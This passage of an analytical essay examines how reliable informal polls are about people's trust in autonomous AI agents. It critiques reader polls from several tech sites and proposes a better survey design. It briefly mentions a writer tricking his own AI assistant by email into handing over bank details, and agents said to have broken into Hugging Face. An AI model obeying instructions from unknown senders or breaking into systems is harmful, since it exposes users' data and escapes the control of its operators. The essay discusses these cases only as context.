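In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. After adjusting for month, model family, kind of work and other factors, each of the four steps from novice to expert was associated with about 9% more actions, or about 40% more in total. So people's knowledge matters even when the model is similar, though expertise here means knowledge of the task, not experience with the agent.

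Capability probably explains why long unattended runs are possible at all, because nobody gains much by leaving an agent alone for 45 minutes if it usually fails after five. Familiarity, in the broad sense that includes learning the settings and growing tired of requests, seems to explain better why some people use so much more of that capability than others. Companies could test this with data they already have or could easily collect:

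| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New users just before and just after a model's release | Experience | Capability, or publicity about it, matters |
| The same users over months with no change of model or settings | Capability | Familiarity or fatigue matters |
| Users given a new model, half of whom are told about it | Actual capability | Perceived capability matters |

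The second comparison would need to include planted dangerous commands to distinguish familiarity from fatigue. Users who approve more requests but still catch the planted commands have probably learned which requests need attention, while those who catch fewer have probably stopped reading.

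## What informal polls can and cannot show

Technology websites and newsletters often ask their readers how much they would let an AI agent do, and speakers ask their audiences for a show of hands. The only people counted are those who saw the question and chose to answer. The results look much like those of a national survey, and writers often quote the two side by side. Three sets of reader polls from 2026 show how much such results can depend on who responded, what they had just read, and which answers the poll offered.

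### What readers could choose

Android Authority, a website about Android devices, asked its readers whether they would give a large language model full access to their computer. Horne (2026) reported the answers in September in *Survey reveals where most of you draw the line*. Of those who responded, 43% would not allow it for security reasons, and another 27% weren't interested. About a quarter would allow it if it were properly secured, and fewer than 4% had no worries. Horne concludes that more than 70% are "outright against the idea".

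That conclusion depends on two answers being opposites, but they overlap. A reader who would give an agent access on a secure system, but thinks no system is secure yet, could accurately answer either that they refuse for security reasons or that they accept on condition of security. If everyone who cited security would change their mind once the problem was fixed, only the 27% who weren't interested would still refuse, and some of them may have no use for an agent. The question was also about *full* access, and someone who refuses that might still let an agent work in one folder.

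Most of the votes date from February, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the September result mainly describes opinion in the winter. A single total can't show whether hostility to AI has grown over the past year, as Horne thinks it has. Horne doesn't say how many people voted, but Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026), which carried the poll, showed 2,386 votes at one point.

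The technology news site eWeek polls readers of its newsletter, *Daily Tech Insider*. Meyers (2026), in *85% Reject an AI Boss*, brings together seven of these polls:

| Subject (2026) | Most cautious answer | Middle answer | Most permissive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude running tasks on a Mac (March) | No: 65.4% | Only while watching it closely: 31.5% | The rest: about 3% |
| Emergency-room diagnosis (May) | No AI: 13.2% | AI under strict human oversight: 59.7% | AI as decision support: 27.1% |
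| Google's Gemini Spark doing everyday tasks (20 May) | No: 62.8% | Low-stakes chores only: 32.1% | The rest: about 5% |
| Autonomous AI at work (1 June) | Not without real-world proof: 78.3% | If it saves enough time and money: 15.1% | Yes: 6.6% |
| Agent on a work PC (29 July) | Suggestions only: 72.8% | Selected folders and apps, with logs: 23.7% | Broad access, with approval for sensitive actions: 3.5% |
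| Forecasting a major storm (13 August) | Humans alone: 5.1% | Humans and AI together: 92.4% | AI alone: 2.5% |
| Working for an AI boss (17 August) | No: 85.4% | With human oversight and a right of appeal: 13.4% | Yes, judging it by results: 1.3% |

Meyers concludes that readers welcome AI's help but resist its authority, and most of the results fit that conclusion. Readers chose AI help under human control both when it was the middle answer, as in the storm question, and when it was the most cautious answer, as in the work PC question. But about two-thirds refused to let Claude run tasks on a Mac, even though they had the option of watching it closely.

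The 78.3% is harder to interpret. The poll had no option for readers who would never trust autonomous AI at work, so the 78.3% could include both people who want to see one successful month and people whom no trial would convince. eWeek (2026) also asked about a change in trust ("Will a more self-aware Claude make you trust autonomous AI at work?"), so the answers don't show how many readers already trusted autonomous AI.

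Meyers notes that the polls were voluntary and unscientific and that different people answered each one, but gives no vote counts. Meyers also chose which seven polls to include, and left out one that is clearly about autonomy. In March, eWeek asked readers whether they would let Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent, rearrange their week.

HackerNoon, a technology publishing site, asked readers in July what they would be most comfortable letting an AI agent do without supervision. The headline of the resulting article, *What Would You Let an AI Agent Do Alone?*, continues "Mostly, Nothing" because "none" came first with 31%. But "none" came first only because the other 69%, who would let an agent do something, had to split their votes among four tasks: booking travel and appointments (19%), writing and deploying software (18%), personal communications (17%) and managing finances (15%).

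HackerNoon thinks finances came last because readers were weighing the stakes. But each reader could pick only one task, so someone willing to hand over all four had to leave out three. The order could also be due to chance. The write-up gives no vote count, but other polls on HackerNoon's polls page drew 119 to 441 voters, and the May poll described in its article *AI’s Real Value Might Just Not Be in Customer Support* drew 382. Even with 400 randomly chosen voters, the four-point gap between travel and finances would be within the margin of error.

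A percentage reported without a count can also hide a tiny sample. In a poll on the website of the software company MathWorks, 44% said they were experimenting with agentic AI, which was four of the nine people who voted.

### What readers had just read

The question about an AI boss appeared directly below an eWeek story about Luna, an AI agent that managed a shop in San Francisco as an experiment. An employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten its own handbook and recommended firing him only after researchers gave it the disciplinary record. The shop was losing money, and one employee called AI management "nauseating". Readers who said no may have been thinking of Luna. If so, they were rejecting an incompetent manager, and their answers are little evidence of whether they would accept a capable one.

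Android Authority's readers had a similar prompt. The article that carried the poll describes how its writer emailed his own AI assistant from an unknown address, asked for bank details, and received a (fake) bank statement in reply. The poll appeared just after a paragraph about "a huge new security risk", so it is not surprising that security was the most popular reason for refusing. The warning was accurate, so the voters may have been better informed than most people, but that also makes them a poor guide to what most people think.

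Before asking its poll question, HackerNoon told readers that agents are becoming more capable but that trust remains a big challenge. It then reported that trust "hasn't caught up to capability" among its readers. It had not asked them how capable they thought agents were, so the part of that finding about capability came from its own introduction.

Informal polls can also show much higher trust. In Gartner's *Would you trust an AI agent to handle site reliability?*, 74 IT professionals voted on whether an agent could keep a website running. Of these, 42% said yes, 54% said "somewhat", with humans involved, and only 4% said no. The "yes" option mentioned that an agent would take pressure off the team. These voters may also differ from eWeek's readers, and the results don't show whether the wording or the voters account for the higher trust.

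### Shows of hands

In a show of hands, people can see each other's answers and may copy them. Suppose a speaker asks 100 developers to raise their hands if they would let an agent change a live database without approval. Privately, 50 would and 50 wouldn't, but half of each group are unsure and look around before answering. If the well-known engineers in the front row keep their hands down and 20 of the unsure supporters copy them, the speaker sees 30 hands. If those engineers raise their hands and 20 of the unsure opponents copy them, the speaker sees 70.

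Copying also makes the audience less informative than its size suggests. If any two people's answers have a correlation of 0.1 because everyone is watching the same front row, 100 people provide only about as much information as nine independent answers (100 divided by 1 + 99 × 0.1). A lowered hand can also mean no, not sure or not listening, and a developer whose manager is in the room may keep hers down whatever she thinks.

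A newsletter can have a similar effect. On 31 August, eWeek told readers that 85.4% of them had rejected an AI boss and that "we" want assistants that need supervision. It then asked, "Where does AI belong on the org chart?" Anyone who voted after reading this knew what the majority had said. A website or speaker can avoid this by collecting answers privately and hiding the totals until voting closes.

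### How large the error can be

Even if everyone answers privately, the people who answer may have different opinions from those who don't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the resulting error:

$$\text{poll result} - \text{true result} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

*N* is the number of people in the population and *n* is the number who answered. *σ* is the standard deviation of the opinion, which for a yes-or-no question is 0.5 when people are evenly divided and less when they mostly agree. *ρ* is the correlation between answering the poll and holding the opinion, across the whole population.

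The formula can be derived by giving everyone two scores. The first is 1 if they answered the poll and 0 if they didn't. The second is 1 if they would refuse an agent autonomy and 0 if they wouldn't. The poll's error is the covariance of the two scores divided by the share of people who answered. Writing the covariance as the correlation between the scores times their standard deviations gives the formula.

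Suppose 1,000 of a website's million readers answer a poll, the correlation is 0.01 and opinion is evenly divided. The error is 0.01 × √999 × 0.5, or about 16 percentage points, so the poll would report that 66% refuse when the truth is 50%. The usual margin of error for 1,000 answers is about 3 points. A random sample would have to be very small to have typical errors of 16 points. Its size would be approximately

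$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{1}{\rho^2} \times \frac{n}{N-n}$$

which is about 10 people here.

A correlation of 0.01 is not small for a poll that hardly anyone answers. In this example, the correlation would have been only about 0.03 even if every voter had been a refuser. At 0.01, 658 of the 500,000 refusers voted, compared with 342 of the 500,000 others, so refusers were almost twice as likely to vote. A difference that large could easily occur in a poll below an article about a hacked computer.

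Collecting more votes from the same mix of people would make the poll look more precise, but not make it more accurate. If refusers were still almost twice as likely to vote, a poll with 10,000 votes would still show 66%. Under the formula, the error would fall to 5 points if the correlation stayed the same, but in this case the correlation would rise to about 0.03 and cancel the benefit of the extra votes.

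Meng uses the 2016 American presidential election as an example. Trump voters were slightly less likely than others to tell a large academic survey how they would vote, and the correlation between voting for Trump and answering was about −0.005. With a correlation that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Meng warns that when a sample is biased in this way, more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

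Random selection works because it keeps the correlation tiny. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that random selection makes the correlation shrink in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the population size. In a population of a million, the correlation is about 0.001, which gives an error of about 1.6 points with 1,000 answers. Real probability polls do somewhat worse because many of the people selected don't respond.

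Nobody can calculate the correlation for the Android Authority poll, because nobody knows what all the site's readers think. Researchers can calculate it for election surveys because they later learn the result. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) did this for a survey of the 2024 presidential election and found correlations no larger than 0.01, yet the survey's effective sample size fell by more than 99% in the biggest states. The survey's designers had tried to match the population, so there is no reason to expect a website poll that accepts every vote to do better.

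The formula counts only errors from who answers, and Meng notes that it assumes the recorded answers can be trusted. It therefore leaves out errors from readers who misunderstand a question. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to criticism of large surveys about Covid-19 vaccination, adds that the correlation doesn't show whether a survey can track trends. If the same kinds of people answer every month, a biased poll might still correctly show that vaccine refusal is rising.

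### Why two totals can't reveal a link

Suppose 80% of a website's readers rate AI agents as highly capable in one poll, and 70% refuse them autonomy in another. As with the polls on driverless cars, these totals only set limits on how many people hold both views. If both figures are exactly right for the same 100 readers, at least 50 hold both views, because only 20 of the 70 who refuse autonomy could be readers who don't rate agents as highly capable. At most 70 hold both, because only 70 refuse autonomy. In general, if the shares are *a*% and *b*%, the overlap is at least *a* + *b* − 100 percent (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of the two shares.

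| Readers who rate agents highly and refuse autonomy | Refusal among the 80 high raters | Refusal among the 20 low raters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62.5% | 100% |
| 56 | 70% | 70% |
| 70 | 87.5% | 0% |

All three rows have the same totals. In the top row, people who think agents are more capable are more willing to let them act alone. In the bottom row they are less willing, which could happen if they feared what a skilled agent could do. In the middle row the two opinions are unrelated.

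The top row also shows that every low rater refuses to grant AI autonomy, so convincing them that agents are capable might change some of their minds. The statement "half of readers think AI is highly capable and still refuse it autonomy" is easy to misread because it sounds as if capability doesn't matter to those readers.

If different people answered the two polls, even the minimum of 50 is unreliable. HackerNoon contrasted its readers' distrust with the confidence of bettors in a market that gave ChatGPT a 78% chance of being the top coding AI that month. The bettors were different people, and they were predicting which AI would come first. One would come first even if they all wrote terrible code, so the odds don't show whether the bettors thought any of them was good.

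Combining both opinions in a single answer doesn't work either. A poll on the technology news site Slashdot, *By the end of 2026, how useful do you think agentic/multi-agent AI*, drew 26,516 votes. Readers could call agents a "game-changer" or choose "moderately helpful for specific tasks, but still need heavy supervision". Someone who thought agents were a game-changer but still needed heavy supervision could express only half of that opinion. One retired reader commented that he had chosen the first answer but would prefer to refuse to use AI at all. His vote recorded his view of what agents can do, but not his preference against using them.

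A show of hands has the advantage of identifying people who rate agents highly but refuse them autonomy. A speaker can ask everyone who thinks agents write good code to raise a hand, then ask those who would not let an agent deploy that code without review to lower it. To learn whether refusal is more common among people who rate agents highly than among others, the speaker would also have to ask everyone else the second question.

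### When a reader poll agrees with a national one

Meyers calls the Quinnipiac finding that 80% of Americans would refuse an AI supervisor "strikingly close" to eWeek's 85.4%, but warns against comparing the newsletter's figures directly with those of other surveys. The warning is sound because eWeek offered a middle answer, which 13.4% of its voters chose. If those people had been forced to say yes or no, the share refusing could have been anywhere from 85% to 99%.

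The match is a weak test of the newsletter's sample, because most kinds of people answered this question similarly. In the Quinnipiac poll, more than 80% of both white-collar and blue-collar workers refused an AI boss, so a newsletter could attract far too many of either group and still get a figure in the eighties. That makes the AI-boss result more believable, but it is no reason to trust eWeek's poll on Gemini Spark, where opinion was more divided and the mix of voters could matter more.

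Two errors can also cancel out. Newsletter readers aren't a cross-section of the country, so even an accurate poll of them could differ from a national one. If only 70% of them would refuse an AI boss, but the story about Luna and differences in who chose to vote together added 15 points, eWeek would still get the same 85%.

The choice of comparison also matters. Meyers cites a study in *JMIR Formative Research* in which 62.8% most trusted a physician's expertise alone, while only 13.2% wanted no AI in eWeek's emergency-room poll. The two asked different questions, so this doesn't prove eWeek's poll wrong, but comparisons that seem to prove its polls right have the same problem. A fairer test would be for eWeek to copy ten questions word for word from recent national surveys and publish the gap between its result and the survey's for each one. If the typical gap were 12 points, readers would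 know roughly how far to trust eWeek's result on a question that no national survey had asked.

### What informal polls are good for

Informal polls can show what opinions exist and why people hold them. One HackerNoon reader wrote that an agent's calendar mistake "takes two seconds" to fix, so how much supervision an agent needs depends on the stakes. A Slashdot reader argued that AI errors are most dangerous when they are fairly rare, because nobody expects them. Psychologists have found something similar in studies of automation complacency. Researchers can turn comments like these into questions for a proper survey, regardless of how many people on Slashdot agree with them.

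An informal poll can also be enough when everyone concerned answers it. If all 12 developers on a team vote on whether their agent may merge code without review, *N* − *n* is zero, and so is the error in Meng's formula. They should still vote privately, because the junior developers may otherwise copy the senior ones.

### A better poll

A website could learn much more from the same number of readers by asking each of them about both capability and permission, for one specific task. It could vary the agent's record and the cost of a mistake at random, so that each reader sees one version of the following:

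> An AI agent changes settings on an online shop's database. In tests, it got [900 / 999] of 1,000 changes right. A wrong change would cost the shop [$50 / $5,000 / $50,000]. A developer can review each change before it takes effect, which costs $20 and catches four out of five errors. How many of the agent's next 1,000 changes do you think would be right? What is the most you would let it do (nothing; suggest changes; make changes after approval; make changes and report them; make changes alone; not sure)?

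The first question measures perceived capability, since some readers won't believe the test results will hold up. The answers to the second question describe permissions without giving reasons, so nobody has to decide whether an answer like "not without real-world proof" means yes or no.

The stakes need some care. The table shows what a reader would do if she simply minimised the average cost, using the rule for when review is worthwhile:

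| Loss from a wrong change | Agent that is right 90% of the time | Agent that is right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | Let it act alone | Let it act alone |
| $5,000 | Review each change | Let it act alone |
| $50,000 | Review each change | Review each change |

Capability changes the decision only in the middle row. If a poll included only the $50,000 loss, readers might appear to ignore capability, even though they had considered it and decided that neither agent was good enough.

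Readers are randomly assigned a version, so the groups should be alike in other ways. If readers give more freedom to the agent with the better record, the record is probably the reason. This holds even for a self-selected sample, although the result may be different for the public. Comparing answers to the two questions within one version is less conclusive, because people who rate the agent highly may also be more adventurous in general.

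To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40%, the website would need about 350 voters for each version, or 2,100 for all six, which is fewer than Android Authority's poll had. Comparing just two versions would take about 700 voters, more than HackerNoon's polls usually get. A website with 400 voters could compare the two agents at $5,000, but it could reliably detect only a larger difference, such as 30% against 45%.

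The website should publish the exact wording, how many people saw each version and how many answered, and a table comparing the answers to the two questions. It should also keep the poll away from news about agents, or show it to half the readers before the story and the other half after, to measure the story's effect. If it also published daily vote counts, anyone could compare the answers from before and after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.
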